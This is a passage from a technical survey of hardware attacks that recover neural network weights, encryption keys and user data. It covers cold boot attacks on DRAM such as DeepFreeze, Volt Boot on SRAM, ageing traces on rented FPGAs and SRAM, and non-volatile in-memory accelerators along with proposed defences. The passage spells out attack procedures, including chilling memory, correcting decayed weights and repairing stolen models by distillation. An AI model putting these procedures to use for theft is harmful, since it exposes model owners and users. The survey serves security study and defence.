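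*Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb, tested 12 DDR4 and DDR5 modules at about 18 °C, without cooling. Most had lost nearly everything within about 3 seconds. The exception was a 4 GB Kingston DDR4 module, which had 0.13% wrong bits after an immediate restart, 5.8% after 20 seconds and 47.5% after 80 seconds. An 8 GB module from the same product family lost its data almost at once, so neither brand nor memory generation reliably predicts how long data lasts. The company ran each series only once. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends staying with a computer for two minutes after shutting it down.

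Several modules, including all three in the DDR5 desktop, showed 50% errors even when the power returned immediately. That is surprisingly fast for charge leakage at 18 °C, so there may be another cause. Many processors scramble data before writing it to DRAM, combining it with a pseudo-random sequence that often changes at each restart. If the sequence changed between writing and reading, intact data would look completely random. The DDR5 results therefore don't establish that the memory cells had lost their charge.

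Scrambling also hinders an attacker, but it was originally designed to reduce electrical noise and is much weaker than encryption. On 2015 Intel processors, Yitbarek and colleagues found 4,096 scrambling sequences per memory channel. Wherever a program had stored zeros, the memory held the scrambling sequence itself, so the researchers could collect all 4,096 from less than 16 MB of copied memory. They used the sequences to recover a disk encryption key from chilled DDR4 memory.

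How much decay an attacker can tolerate depends on the data they want. 3mdeb simulated errors in a sentence and in an uncompressed picture. The sentence was unintelligible with 10% of its bits wrong, but edges in the picture were still visible at 40%. A user's photograph may therefore outlast their prompt by some seconds. However, a prompt usually exists in several copies, which an attacker could compare to correct some of the errors.

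### A model from a frozen Raspberry Pi

In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) used a cold boot attack to steal neural networks. They targeted the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a small USB accelerator, attached to a Raspberry Pi single-board computer. The Pi stores the model on an SD card as two files, one for the architecture and one for the weights. Intel's OpenVINO software loads both into the Pi's memory, interprets them and passes the model to the stick.

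The researchers read only the Pi's memory, not the stick's. They call it SRAM, but a Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM, which explains why the data survived. While the model was in use, they chilled the memory chip with air duster, then restarted the Pi from their own SD card and copied the memory, which the Pi's start-up code had not cleared. They estimate that the equipment cost less than $10, compared with $1,000 to more than $100,000 for earlier methods that extract weights by measuring a device's emissions or disturbing its circuits.

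The copy was about 99.96% correct at −30 °C and 99% correct at −20 °C, but only 62% correct at −10 °C, not far above the 50% expected by chance. In a laboratory at 24 °C the chip warmed up quickly, so a few seconds' delay could spoil the attack. Repeating the attack and taking the majority value for each bit did not help, because the same cells failed each time.

Finding the model in the copied memory was much easier than it would be on a GPU. The architecture file is plain text between two known markers, and the researchers repaired its damaged words with a syntax checker and a dictionary. They also learned from this file how many weights to expect. The weights were stored one after another as 32-bit numbers, so the researchers searched for a stretch of that length that was not valid text and in which at least 90% of the values were between −5 and 5.

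They tried this 100 times on each of six small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They recovered the architecture every time. The stolen copies lost at most 0.5% of the original accuracy, so a copy of a classifier that was right 80% of the time would be right at least 79.6% of the time. For one of the classifiers, 97.7% of the adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer) that fooled the original also fooled the copy, so a thief could use the copy to look for the original's weak points.

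The error rate is less certain than its effect. Won and colleagues report a rate of 0.04%, but also a 0.00027% chance of a 1 turning into a 0 and a 0.000009% chance of a 0 turning into a 1. The first figure is more than a hundred times larger than either of the others. Even if 0.04% counts damaged weights instead of damaged bits, the two probabilities would give only about 0.004%. If the true rate was at the low end, the attack had unusually good conditions, and a loss of 0.5% is an optimistic estimate for other attackers.

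### Why encrypting the model files did not help

OpenVINO lets developers encrypt their model files, and the researchers assumed that the owner had done this, encrypted the SD card and set a password on the Pi. None of this affected the attack. The software has to decrypt the files before it can interpret them, so the Pi's memory held the unencrypted model whenever the model was running. File encryption protects a device that has already been off for a while when someone steals it. Intel learned of the attack in March 2021 and recommended running the model in a secure enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects. Cheap host computers often don't have one.

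If the model file is encrypted, an attacker can get a more accurate copy by recovering the file's key than by reading the decayed weights from memory. The program needs the key in memory to decrypt the file, and encryption software commonly also stores a longer series of values calculated from the key to save time. Halderman and colleagues used these extra values to correct errors. With 10% of the bits decayed, they could rebuild nearly any 128-bit key of the widely used AES cipher within seconds. With the key, an attacker could decrypt the file on the SD card and recover every weight exactly. Won and colleagues did not try this, and it would fail if the program had wiped the key after loading the model.

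### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Weights have no such redundancy, so an attacker can't calculate what a damaged one used to be. Suppose that 0.1% of bits are wrong, close to the rate in the Kingston module after an immediate restart, and that errors strike independently. The chance that a weight of *n* bits is untouched is then

0.999^n

which is 96.8% for 32-bit weights, 98.4% for 16-bit weights and 99.2% for 8-bit weights. In a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, about 111 million would be wrong. Whether the model still works depends on which bits changed.

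A 32-bit weight has the same layout as a bfloat16 weight, but with 23 fraction bits instead of seven. A weight of 0.05 is 1.6 × 2^(−5), so its exponent field holds −5 + 127 = 122, or 01111010 in binary. Single flips change it as follows:

| Bit that flips | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 1.7 × 10^37 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 1 to 0 | 2.7 × 10^−21 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 1 to 0 | 0.0125 |
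| Lowest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 1 to 0 | 0.034 |
| Sign bit | 0 to 1 | −0.05 |

One weight of 10^37 can swamp every other number in the calculation, but it is easy to spot. Won and colleagues treated any weight outside the range −5 to 5 as damaged and halved it until it fell inside. In this example that gives 3.2, which is plausible but 64 times too large. An attacker who expects only small weights can do better by setting the highest exponent bit back to 0, because that bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in absolute value. This recovers 0.05 exactly.

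In a model compressed to 8-bit integers, a flipped bit moves a weight by at most half of the available range, so it can't produce an absurd value. But every pattern of eight bits is a legitimate weight, so the attacker can't tell which weights have changed.

DRAM cells decay to 0 in some parts of a chip and to 1 in others, so the same error rate can do very different damage in different parts. Where cells decay to 0, the highest exponent bit of a small weight is already 0 and almost always stays 0. Weights there shrink, and some negative ones turn positive. A weight that shrinks to 10^−21 acts like a missing connection, and most networks still work well with a few connections missing. Where cells decay to 1, weights grow, positive ones may turn negative, and a few become implausibly large. Checking for such values is therefore useful mainly in memory that decays to 1.

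An attacker who has the hardware can find out which regions fade to 0 and which fade to 1 by letting the memory fade completely and then reading it, as Yitbarek and colleagues describe. Then any 1 in a region that fades to 0 is almost certainly genuine, and only the 0s are in doubt. *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* (2021) notes that researchers usually assume either no flips in the wrong direction or a rate of 0.05% to 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% matters for weights, because one weight in a thousand in a region that fades to 0 would have its highest exponent bit wrongly set to 1.

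### Repairing a badly damaged copy

Won and colleagues also simulated a less successful attack by applying the error rates from the 2008 study to their own models, so that 1% of 1s turned into 0s and 0.1% of 0s turned into 1s. Accuracy fell by as much as 70%, which would take a classifier from 80% correct to 24%. They blame the many small errors in the fraction bits, which the range check can't detect. If they used the same halving rule here, it probably did more harm than those small errors, because it would have left about one weight in a thousand with a size between 2.5 and 5, when most weights in a trained network are far below 1.

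The researchers repaired such a copy with knowledge distillation, in which a student network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The student was the damaged copy, and the teacher was the network on the victim's own device, which works normally again once its SD card is back in place. The researchers first set the implausible weights to zero, then gave both networks the same pictures and adjusted the student until its answers matched the teacher's.

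The researchers did not need the original training data. Using 10,000 unlabelled photographs from a different collection, they reduced the accuracy loss of the six CIFAR-10 models to between 3% and 8%. With 5,000 photographs, the loss was between 4% and 14%. The method also worked on three larger networks that they had adapted from public ones, with losses between 3% and 10%. The attacker only had to recover the final layers of these networks because the rest was already public.

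This repair requires the attacker to keep sending pictures to the victim's device and to see the probability it assigns to each category. Someone with that access could train an imitation without freezing anything, so the stolen weights are best seen as a head start. Won and colleagues tried to measure that head start using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They repaired one damaged model to within 3.6% of the original accuracy, while a fresh network of the same design ended up 34% below it. But the fresh network seems to have been trained on ordinary labels rather than the victim's answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights.

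The stolen copies revealed little about the training data. When the researchers used a lightly damaged copy to reconstruct training examples, the original model classified the results less accurately than real photographs, with an average accuracy loss of 47%.

Nobody appears to have published a cold boot attack on a neural network since DeepFreeze. Its networks were all small by today's standards, and the effect of the same error rates on a language model remains untested. The basic weakness, a full copy of the model in the host's unprotected memory, does not depend on the model's size.

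### Memory on the processor chip

Data in SRAM is much harder to preserve by cooling. SRAM cells store very little charge, and when the power returns, each one settles into its own state regardless of what it held before. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks (2025) cite measurements in which SRAM partly kept its data for a few milliseconds below −110 °C, but disconnecting a battery or a plug takes several hundred milliseconds. When they cut the power to a Raspberry Pi 4 for a few milliseconds at 0, −5 and −40 °C, about 50% of the bits in its caches were wrong each time. Halderman and colleagues cite work in which some older, standalone SRAM chips kept data for longer, even at room temperature.

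In 2022, Mahmod and Hicks showed that an attacker can read secrets that never leave the processor chip, which security engineers had thought were safe from cold boot attacks. Their attack, Volt Boot, works without cooling the chip. A modern chip has several power domains, sections with separate supply pins, so that it can adjust or switch off each one independently. The attacker connects an outside power source to the domain that feeds the SRAM and then cuts the main supply. The rest of the chip shuts down and restarts, but the SRAM keeps its contents as long as the outside source is connected. The attacker then runs software that reads them.

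Mahmod and Hicks carried this out on three boards with Arm processors. On the two Raspberry Pis, the first-level caches and the large vector registers kept all their data. With Linux running on the Pi 4, they recovered at least 99.8% of a test array that took up no more than half of the 32 KB data cache, and 86% to 92% of one that filled it, because other programs had already pushed some of the array out. On the third board, they read 128 KB of on-chip memory with 2.7% of bits wrong, because the chip's start-up code had overwritten part of it. On the Pis, the graphics processor overwrites the larger second-level cache at start-up, which protected the data there.

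The researchers recovered test patterns, program instructions and a picture, but no neural network. On an ordinary GPU, a similar attack would yield only the last tiles and intermediate results in the scratchpads and registers. Chips that hold a small model entirely in SRAM, as some AI chips for sensors and cameras do, would leak far more. The attacker also needs access to a supply pin and a way to run their own software after the restart. A device can block the attack by starting only software signed by its manufacturer or by resetting its SRAM in hardware, although Mahmod and Hicks found that such resets are uncommon.

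### Data-centre GPUs

The attacks so far have succeeded on PCs and small boards. Data-centre GPUs usually use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips inside the same package as the processor. Most other graphics cards use GDDR, a type of DRAM soldered around the GPU. Both store data as charge in capacitors, like any other DRAM, so they must keep it for some time after a power cut.

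There appears to be no published measurement of how long HBM holds data after the power is cut, and no well-known one for GDDR. Maurice and colleagues found their test strings gone from NVIDIA cards after switching the power off and on, but this doesn't show how long the data lasted. The nearest evidence on HBM comes from tests with the power on. Kwon, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Temperature Estimation of HBM2 Channels with Tail Distribution of Retention Errors*, slowed the refresh of an HBM2 stack on an FPGA board until each cell had to hold its charge for about 2 seconds. At 70 to 80 °C, only a small minority of unusually leaky cells failed. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, tested six HBM2 chips, but for bits that flip when a program repeatedly activates neighbouring rows, rather than for how long cells hold their charge.

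Kwon and colleagues' result suggests that most HBM cells could keep their data through an interruption of a second or two, even when hot. It does not show that an attacker could read the data afterwards, because a real power cut also shuts down the circuits that control the cells, and the memory has to go through its start-up procedure before anyone can use it.

Reading the data would be difficult. Yitbarek and colleagues point out that soldering memory to a board makes an attack more cumbersome but does not prevent it, since a determined attacker can remove the chips or restart the device with other software. But nobody can pull an HBM stack out of its package in a few seconds, so the attacker would have to read it through its own GPU. Server GPUs normally have error correction. On the older NVIDIA cards that Maurice and colleagues tested, error correction made the driver clear the memory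 when it loaded. If current GPUs do the same at start-up, the restart destroys the data.

Chilling a GPU is awkward too, because its memory sits under a heatsink or a liquid-cooled plate, and deep cold might keep the memory from starting. Altera's *Why does the Intel® Stratix® 10 HBM2 IP calibration success signal stay* gives 0 °C as the minimum operating temperature for HBM2. On Altera's FPGA, the memory controller stays in reset until the chip is at least that warm. An attacker who had chilled the stack below that temperature to preserve the data would have to let it warm up before reading it, and the memory would not be refreshed in the meantime. Other controllers may behave differently. Even then, the attacker would get only part of a large model from one GPU, since operators split such models over several.

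The host computer is an easier target, as it was in DeepFreeze. Most servers use ordinary socketed memory modules. The weights pass through them on the way to the GPU, and Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory, so a complete copy of the model may stay there until another program needs the space. The host also holds prompt text and any parts of the KV cache that the serving engine has moved out of the GPU. Unless the processor encrypts this memory, someone who can open the server while it is running could chill the modules and move them to a machine set up to read them. If a large model is spread over many modules, the attacker would have to keep all of them cold.

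## Traces left in ageing transistors

Bias temperature instability (BTI) can leave a faint record of data in a chip's transistors even after the chip has lost all its stored charge. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. If the gate stays at one voltage for hours, charge becomes trapped in the insulating layer beside it and shifts the threshold, so the transistor switches slightly more slowly. Heat and higher voltages speed up the shift.

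Logic circuits pair two types of transistor, one that pulls the output up to 1 and one that pulls it down to 0. A steady 0 at the input ages the first type and a steady 1 ages the second, so measuring which one has slowed down can reveal the value the circuit held.

Engineers commonly model the shift as a power of time:

threshold shift ≈ A × t^n

*A* depends on the chip, its temperature and its voltage, and *n* is often about 1/6. Under this model, holding a value ten times as long increases the shift by a factor of only 1.5, and one day produces 37% of a full year's shift. *UnTrustZone* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2024) describes the growth as logarithmic, which also means that it slows over time.

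Part of the shift disappears once the voltage is removed or reversed, but the rest can last a long time. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Zick and others kept data on an FPGA for 922 hours at high temperature, left the chip without power for several weeks, and still recovered the data. Zick's team needed an external oscillator to measure timing, and someone renting an FPGA over the internet could not attach one.

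### Reading a previous tenant's bits

*Pentimento* showed that a remote customer can read such traces too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises to scrub an FPGA's state when a tenant gives up the device. Scrubbing removes the stored data but does not reverse ageing.

Drewes and colleagues targeted the FPGA's routes, the wires that carry signals across the chip through a series of transistors. Longer routes pass through more transistors, so the tiny slowdowns add up. The researchers describe a route's length by the time a signal takes to cross it, from 1,000 to 10,000 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second). After a route has held a 1, falling signals (from 1 to 0) take longer to cross it. After a 0, rising signals do. The researchers therefore tracked a single number:

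Δ = falling delay − rising delay

In theory, Δ increases if the route held a 1 and decreases if it held a 0.

To measure the delays, the attacker loads a circuit called a time-to-digital converter onto the rented FPGA. The circuit sends a signal through the route and into a chain of identical delay elements, then records how many elements the signal has reached at a set moment. Each element represents about 2.8 ps, so a signal that reaches one fewer element than before has slowed by about that much. The slowdown on AWS was usually less than one element's delay, but averaging many samples can reveal it. If the signal reaches element 39 in some samples and 38 in others, a change in the proportions shows a change in delay.

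The attacker also has to know which route carried which bit. This information is public for some designs. For example, Xilinx's FINN project distributes ready-made FPGA designs for neural networks with their source code, so anyone can work out where the weights go.

The researchers considered two attacks. In the first, the victim is a company that rents out an FPGA design on AWS's marketplace without revealing the design's contents. The attacker measures the empty board's routes, runs the rented design for as long as they like, and measures again. In the second, the victim is an earlier tenant who loaded private data while the design was running. The attacker has no earlier measurements to compare with, so they set every route to 0 and watch for recovery. Routes that used to hold a 1 recover noticeably, while those that held a 0 change little.

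The second attack works only if the attacker gets the victim's board, preferably soon. An attacker could rent every free board just before the victim leaves. Drewes and colleagues often ran into AWS's limit on available boards, which suggests that this might not take many boards. The attacker could also recognise individual boards by their physical quirks, as *PhasePrint* (2025) does by provoking timing faults. The *Pentimento* researchers kept their own board and let AWS wipe it, rather than trying to track down a stranger's.

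### What the measurements showed

The researchers held random bits on a new board for 200 hours in an oven at 60 °C. This shifted Δ by 10 to 11 ps on the longest routes and 1 to 2 ps on the shortest, roughly a thousandth of the total delay. They then reversed every bit. Routes that had held a 1 returned to their original timing within 30 to 50 hours, but those that had held a 0 took more than 200 hours.

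The traces were fainter on AWS's boards, which may have been in use for up to four years. In an earlier version of *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) measured shifts of at most 2 ps on the longest routes and 0.2 ps on the shortest after 200 hours.

The 2024 version tested eight AWS boards, with only 24 hours of exposure. Using only measurements from the recovery period, the researchers correctly identified more than 80% of the bits on 5,000 ps routes on seven boards. Guessing would get 50%. The results were best in the first two hours. On 1,000 ps routes, only three boards reached 80% within 12 hours.

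On six of the eight boards, Δ moved in the opposite direction from the one theory predicts. Drewes and colleagues suspect that the boards' voltage regulators or the sensor's initial tuning caused the reversal. An attacker can get around this by trying both the recovered bits and their inverse, but the reversal means the researchers do not fully understand the signal on those boards.

In the most realistic test, the researchers used their own encryption design rather than a marketplace product. Its 64 units shared one key memory, which made the routes long. The researchers kept a random key loaded for 24 hours, let AWS wipe the board, and measured for another 24 hours. Using measurements from both periods, as in the marketplace attack, they recovered a complete 128-bit AES key on five of eight boards. Their first guesses had between one and five wrong bits, which a search corrected in under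 a second.

The researchers recovered no complete keys when they used only the later measurements, as in the attack on an earlier tenant. Most boards gave seven wrong bits, including at least one that the method had rated as reliable. Even for the best board, finding the key would have taken about 2^62 trial encryptions.

The researchers tested the attack on AWS's F1 machines and notified AWS in July 2022. AWS has since released a second generation, F2 (*Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available*, 2025). There appears to be no published test of the attack on F2.

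### Start-up values in SRAM

Ageing also leaves a trace in SRAM that an attacker can read without measuring any delays. When an SRAM cell powers on, the faster of its two switches determines whether it starts as 0 or 1. Because of small manufacturing differences, most cells tend to start with the same value each time. On one microcontroller, Mahmod and Hicks found that about 90% of cells always did. Storing a value for a long time ages the cell in a way that makes it more likely to start with the opposite value.

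A single chip reveals only some of its data. A cell that started as 0 when new and still does may have stored a 1, which strengthened its preference for 0, or a 0 that did not age it enough to change that preference. Nearly half of a chip's cells reveal nothing for this reason, as Hovanes, Zhong and Guin explain in *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022). Other chips that stored the same data can fill the gaps, because their cells have different preferences. The researchers stored the same black-and-white image on six chips at 85 °C and took a majority vote for each bit. They recovered part of the image after four hours of ageing, and after 12 hours even one chip gave a clear impression of it.

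That method requires a record of each chip's start-up values from when it was new, which few attackers would have. Tisha, Odom and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Secrets*, did not need this record. They recorded the used chips' start-up values, then heated the chips to 100 °C for 12 hours while filling them alternately with 1s and 0s. This aged both sides of each cell evenly and roughly restored its original preference. Comparing the start-up values from before and after the treatment revealed the data.

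One copy of the data revealed 20.98% of the image, four copies revealed 56.29%, and 32 copies revealed 99.08%. The 32 copies came from sections of only two chips, so an attacker with 32 separately used products might recover less.

An attacker who has a working device can also create the imprint deliberately. In *UnTrustZone*, Mahmod and Hicks raised the SRAM's voltage and temperature while it held a secret. They then had the chip erase its memory, which unlocked debugging access, and read the start-up values. They found 13 devices from eight manufacturers susceptible to this method:

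| Target | Time under stress | Bits recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Memory holding an AES key, on a microcontroller | 16 hours | 97.2% |
| Firmware on another microcontroller, one unit | 24 hours | 87% to 89% |
| The same firmware, three units combined | 24 hours each | 95.8% |
| Processor caches of a Raspberry Pi 4 | 120 hours | About 93% |

The first microcontroller ran at four times its normal voltage. At normal voltage, 16 hours at 85 °C had little effect, and Mahmod and Hicks expect ordinary use to take decades to leave a readable imprint. Hovanes and colleagues got results from heat within hours, but they used different chips and had the original start-up values for comparison. Neither team tested products that had aged naturally, so the risk from discarded hardware remains uncertain. In its security advisory *SRAM Aging Attacks* (2023), the processor designer Arm rates the likelihood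 of an *UnTrustZone* attack as low because the attack is complex and invasive. Arm considers it most relevant to secrets that many devices share, such as the keys in subscription TV cards.

### Could ageing reveal a neural network?

Nobody appears to have recovered a neural network from ageing traces. Drewes and colleagues name weights as a possible target but recovered only random bits and encryption keys. The SRAM researchers recovered images, keys and firmware. Other work on ageing in AI hardware has different aims. For instance, *Older and Wiser* (2024) uses another form of transistor ageing to protect weights from theft.

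An attacker's best target would be a product, such as a camera, that keeps a small network in the same SRAM cells for months or years. Every unit has the same weights, so the attacker could buy many used units and combine the data recovered from them. If 99.08% of the weight bits were correct, about 93% of 8-bit weights would be intact. A network can still work with some damaged weights, whereas one wrong bit makes an encryption key useless. However, a key is easier to repair because an attacker can test each candidate key on a known message. There is no equally quick way to test a single weight.

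Fixed weights on an FPGA may not be exposed to the *Pentimento* attack. If the design stores them in memory blocks and reads them one after another, the routes carry constantly changing values. If the weights are constants in the design, the compiler may merge them into the surrounding logic, leaving no long route to measure. Large networks are also harder to attack because they have so many weights. The researchers used 256 sensors to read one key, and at 256 weights per sensor layout, an attacker would need about 3,900 layouts for a network with a million one-bit weights.

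A large language model on a GPU is a much poorer target. Its weights may stay in device memory for months, but that memory is DRAM, which none of these studies tested. In the on-chip SRAM, new weights keep replacing old ones. An H100's scratchpads total about 30 MB, so the GPU has to load a 14 GB model through them in several hundred pieces to produce each token. Each cell ages according to the average of all the bits it has held. From that average, an attacker might learn that the highest exponent bit was nearly always 0, which is true of most models, but could not recover any individual weight.

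### Defences and their limits

Inverting the stored bits at regular intervals makes both types of transistor age at a similar rate, so most of the trace cancels out. Drewes and colleagues suggest doing this every hour, for example. But with *n* = 1/6, a fresh transistor undergoes 59% of a day's shift in the first hour, so shorter intervals would probably be safer. The design needs extra logic to track which bits are inverted. Inversion by software would not stop *UnTrustZone*, because the high voltage freezes the processor, which stops the software.

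Moving the data around the chip, or to another rented board, reduces the time it spends in any one place. But it also leaves faint traces in more places, which could give an attacker more evidence. Designers can also shorten the routes that carry secrets, although current design tools mainly optimise the routes that limit speed.

A cloud provider could rest each board for days or weeks before renting it out again. The laboratory results suggest that if routes held the opposite value during recovery, two days would remove most traces of stored 1s, but traces of 0s would take more than a week to remove. Switching the board off may be less effective, since Zick's team recovered data after weeks without power. A tenant can instead keep the board after finishing and run it with inverted data, at their own expense. Rest periods do not prevent the marketplace attack, because the attacker has the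 board throughout.

The simplest protection for SRAM is to overwrite it at every start-up before anyone can read it. The imprint remains in the transistors, but the overwrite erases the start-up values that would reveal it. Mahmod and Hicks calculate that one microcontroller would need 640 microseconds to clear its 320 KB. Arm warns that an attacker must not be able to disable or replace the clearing software.

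Providers can also reject FPGA designs that contain delay sensors. AWS already bans self-oscillating circuits, an older type of sensor. But time-to-digital converters use the same parts as many ordinary designs, and the one in *Pentimento* passed AWS's checks. *MaliGNNoma* (2024) proposes a neural network to recognise malicious circuits, though a strict filter could also reject legitimate designs. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) used time-to-digital converters to reconstruct colour images while a neural network was processing them.

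## Accelerators whose memory keeps weights without power

Some accelerators store a model's weights in non-volatile cells and do the arithmetic in those same cells, an approach called in-memory computing. The cells are designed to hold the weights for years with the power off, so a thief who gets such a chip doesn't need to cool it or look for traces of ageing.

### How a crossbar multiplies

The usual design is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. Each cell then passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage on its row, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up in the column's wire:

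current in column c = g(1,c) × v(1) + g(2,c) × v(2) + …

Suppose a crossbar has two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 | 40 |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 30 | 20 |

The columns then carry these currents, in microamperes:

column 1: 10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5

column 2: 40 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 10

These are the two weighted sums that a neural network layer needs, and the chip computes them without moving any weights. A converter at the end of each column turns the current into a digital number. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells. If a cell can hold only one bit, they spread an 8-bit weight over eight cells.

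Many crossbars use memristors, including resistive memory (RRAM), in which voltage pulses form or dissolve a thin conducting thread. Others use phase-change memory, magnetic memory or flash.

Designers want the weights to persist because many of these chips are meant for battery-powered devices that sleep most of the time. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*, point out that non-volatile cells take up less room than SRAM, draw no power while idle, and spare the chip from reloading the model on waking. But a lost, stolen or discarded chip still contains a copy of the model. Users' inputs are less exposed because they enter the crossbar as voltages, and intermediate results typically go into volatile buffers.

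### What someone holding the chip can try

The most direct attack is to read the cells through the chip's own circuits. In the example above, applying 0.1 volts to row 1 alone produces currents of 1 and 4 microamperes. Dividing these by the voltage gives the conductances, 10 and 40 microsiemens. Repeating the measurement for each row recovers the whole matrix.

Chips need circuits for reading single cells because programming a cell is imprecise. The chip writes a value, reads it back through a high-resolution converter, and corrects it until it is close enough. Huang and colleagues identify the converter's output as a weak point. According to *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023), a person who monitors the programming during factory testing could also collect the weights.

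If the chip offers no way to read cells from outside, an attacker can open the package and put fine probes on its wires. The cells are so close together that probing one may damage its neighbours, which again makes the converter outputs the easier target.

An attacker who can't read the memory cells can still feed the chip inputs, record its outputs and train another model to reproduce them. This works on any model, but when the attacker has the chip, no service limits or counts the queries.

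These attacks appear mostly as assumptions in papers that propose defences. Nobody appears to have published the theft of a complete model from a commercial in-memory accelerator. The assumption that the cells can be read is sound, given how chips program them, but what it would take to read them on a real product is unknown. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) also criticises studies of the devices for often reporting noise and variation without defining what an attacker knows or can reach.

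Noise and variation make theft harder. Two cells programmed to the same value differ slightly, conductances drift over time, and each converter has its own small error. But the owner needs the chip to work despite these faults, so they can't be very large while it is in use. Lillis and colleagues cite simulations in which random drift harmed accuracy less than drift in one direction. An attacker could partly correct drift in one direction by rescaling all the weights, so drift would probably protect only chips that have been out of use for a long time.

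### Why encrypting everything is difficult

A crossbar can compute only with the values stored in its cells, so encrypted weights produce meaningless currents. The chip therefore has to decrypt the weights and write them back before using them, then encrypt them and write them again afterwards.

*Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for how long decryption takes. The image classifier VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, and writing one resistive cell takes about 100 nanoseconds. With one cell per weight, decrypting the model would take about 14 seconds if the chip wrote the cells one at a time, or about 14 milliseconds if it wrote 1,024 at once.

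The cells also wear out, typically after a million to ten billion writes. Decrypting and re-encrypting the model for every image takes two writes per cell. At ten images per second, the weakest cells would last 14 hours and the strongest about 16 years.

The chip could instead decrypt the model once when it starts and encrypt it again when it shuts down. This causes little wear, but the weights are readable the whole time the chip is running. If a thief cuts the power, the chip can't encrypt them again, and they stay readable in memory, whereas in DRAM they would soon fade.

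Another option is to read the encrypted weights out of the array and decrypt them in a separate circuit. As Huang and colleagues note, the chip would then have to read the weights row by row and would lose the speed and energy savings of computing in memory. Accelerators that use non-volatile memory only for storage, and compute elsewhere, do not have this problem and can keep the stored copy encrypted.

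### Encrypting only the most influential weights

Cai and colleagues tried to escape the conflict by changing very few weights. Their method, sparse fast gradient encryption, works as follows:

1. Before installing the model, its owner runs it on test data and calculates how strongly each weight affects the error.
2. In each layer, the owner selects the weights with the strongest effect, for example 20 of them.
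3. The owner moves each selected weight by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the error.
4. The key records where the selected weights are and which way they moved. To decrypt, the chip moves them back.

Changing at most 20 weights per layer cut the accuracy of ResNet-101, a classifier with 1,000 image categories, from 77.4% to 0.14%, about the same as guessing. The whole key would be less than 8 KB. The chip decrypts each layer just before using it and encrypts it again afterwards. It prepares later layers while earlier ones run, so only the first layer causes a delay. The researchers calculate this delay as about 1 microsecond for resistive memory and 4 microseconds for phase-change memory. They simulated all this and did not build a chip.

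The method still rewrites the same few cells for every image. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend it for occasional use, such as face recognition on a phone, or together with a technique that spreads the writes over many cells.

It also leaves one layer readable at a time. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *TDPP*, point out that an attacker could work out when each layer runs, cut the power at that moment and read the layer. Repeating this for every layer would give the attacker the whole model. Comparing a layer's decrypted and encrypted states would also reveal its key.

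Wong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SNNGX*, protect spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons send all-or-nothing pulses, without rewriting the cells. Gradients, the measure of influence that Cai's team used, work poorly on such networks, so they use a genetic search. It starts with 100 versions of a layer in which nearly all the weights have the wrong sign. In each round, the search keeps the 60 versions that do the most damage with the fewest changes, replaces the others with combinations of pairs of those 60, and restores some of the signs at random.

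In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the search found 37 bits, out of 9.5 million, that reduced accuracy from 98.1% to 19.7% when flipped. It took about 820,000 random bit flips to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

The chip multiplies with the bits as stored and corrects the result afterwards, so it never writes the correct bits back to memory. If a stored bit is the opposite of the true one, an input of 0 still gives the right product, 0, while an input of 1 gives the opposite of the right product, which the chip can then flip. This avoids both the wear from rewriting and the moment when the weights are readable. But the chip has to handle the products as digital bits and add them in a separate circuit, rather than letting the currents add up in the wire.

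In simulation, the decryption circuits took up 4.7% of the chip's area and added no delay, although they limited the chip to 25 MHz. Wong and colleagues report that their method uses between 59 and 6,780 times less energy than rewriting randomly chosen bits. The saving comes entirely from involving fewer bits, since correcting one bit takes 14.75 picojoules and writing a cell takes only about 1 picojoule.

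Encrypting so few bits also makes guessing easier. In one network with 17 flipped bits in a layer of 1,152 weights, recovering only five could restore 40% accuracy. Wong and colleagues estimate that finding five would take decades on one consumer graphics card, but an attacker with thousands of cards could divide the work. The researchers recommend encrypting at least 30 weights in any layer.

A more serious weakness of both methods is that nearly all the weights remain correct, so a thief might repair the model by training it a little further. Cai and colleagues did not test this. Wong and colleagues assume that the attacker can't get the private training data or retrain the model, partly because privacy law restricts the use of such data. But a thief may not obey the law, and public data exists for many tasks. DeepFreeze repaired its damaged copies with unrelated photographs and the victim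 device's answers, and someone who has stolen a working in-memory chip may have both.

### Shuffling rows and columns

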